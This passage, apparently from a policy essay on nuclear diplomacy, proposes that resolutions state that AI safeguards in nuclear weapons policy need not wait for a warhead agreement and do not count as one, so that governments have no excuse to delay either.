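Japan's formula, under which risk reduction is neither a substitute nor a prerequisite for disarmament, could also be extended to answer Russia. An added sentence could state that AI safeguards need not wait for an agreement on warheads and do not count as one. This would deny governments an excuse to delay either the safeguards or the agreement. Countries without nuclear weapons could include the sentence in their own resolutions without anyone's permission, though nuclear-armed states could ignore it, as they have ignored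 much stronger language.
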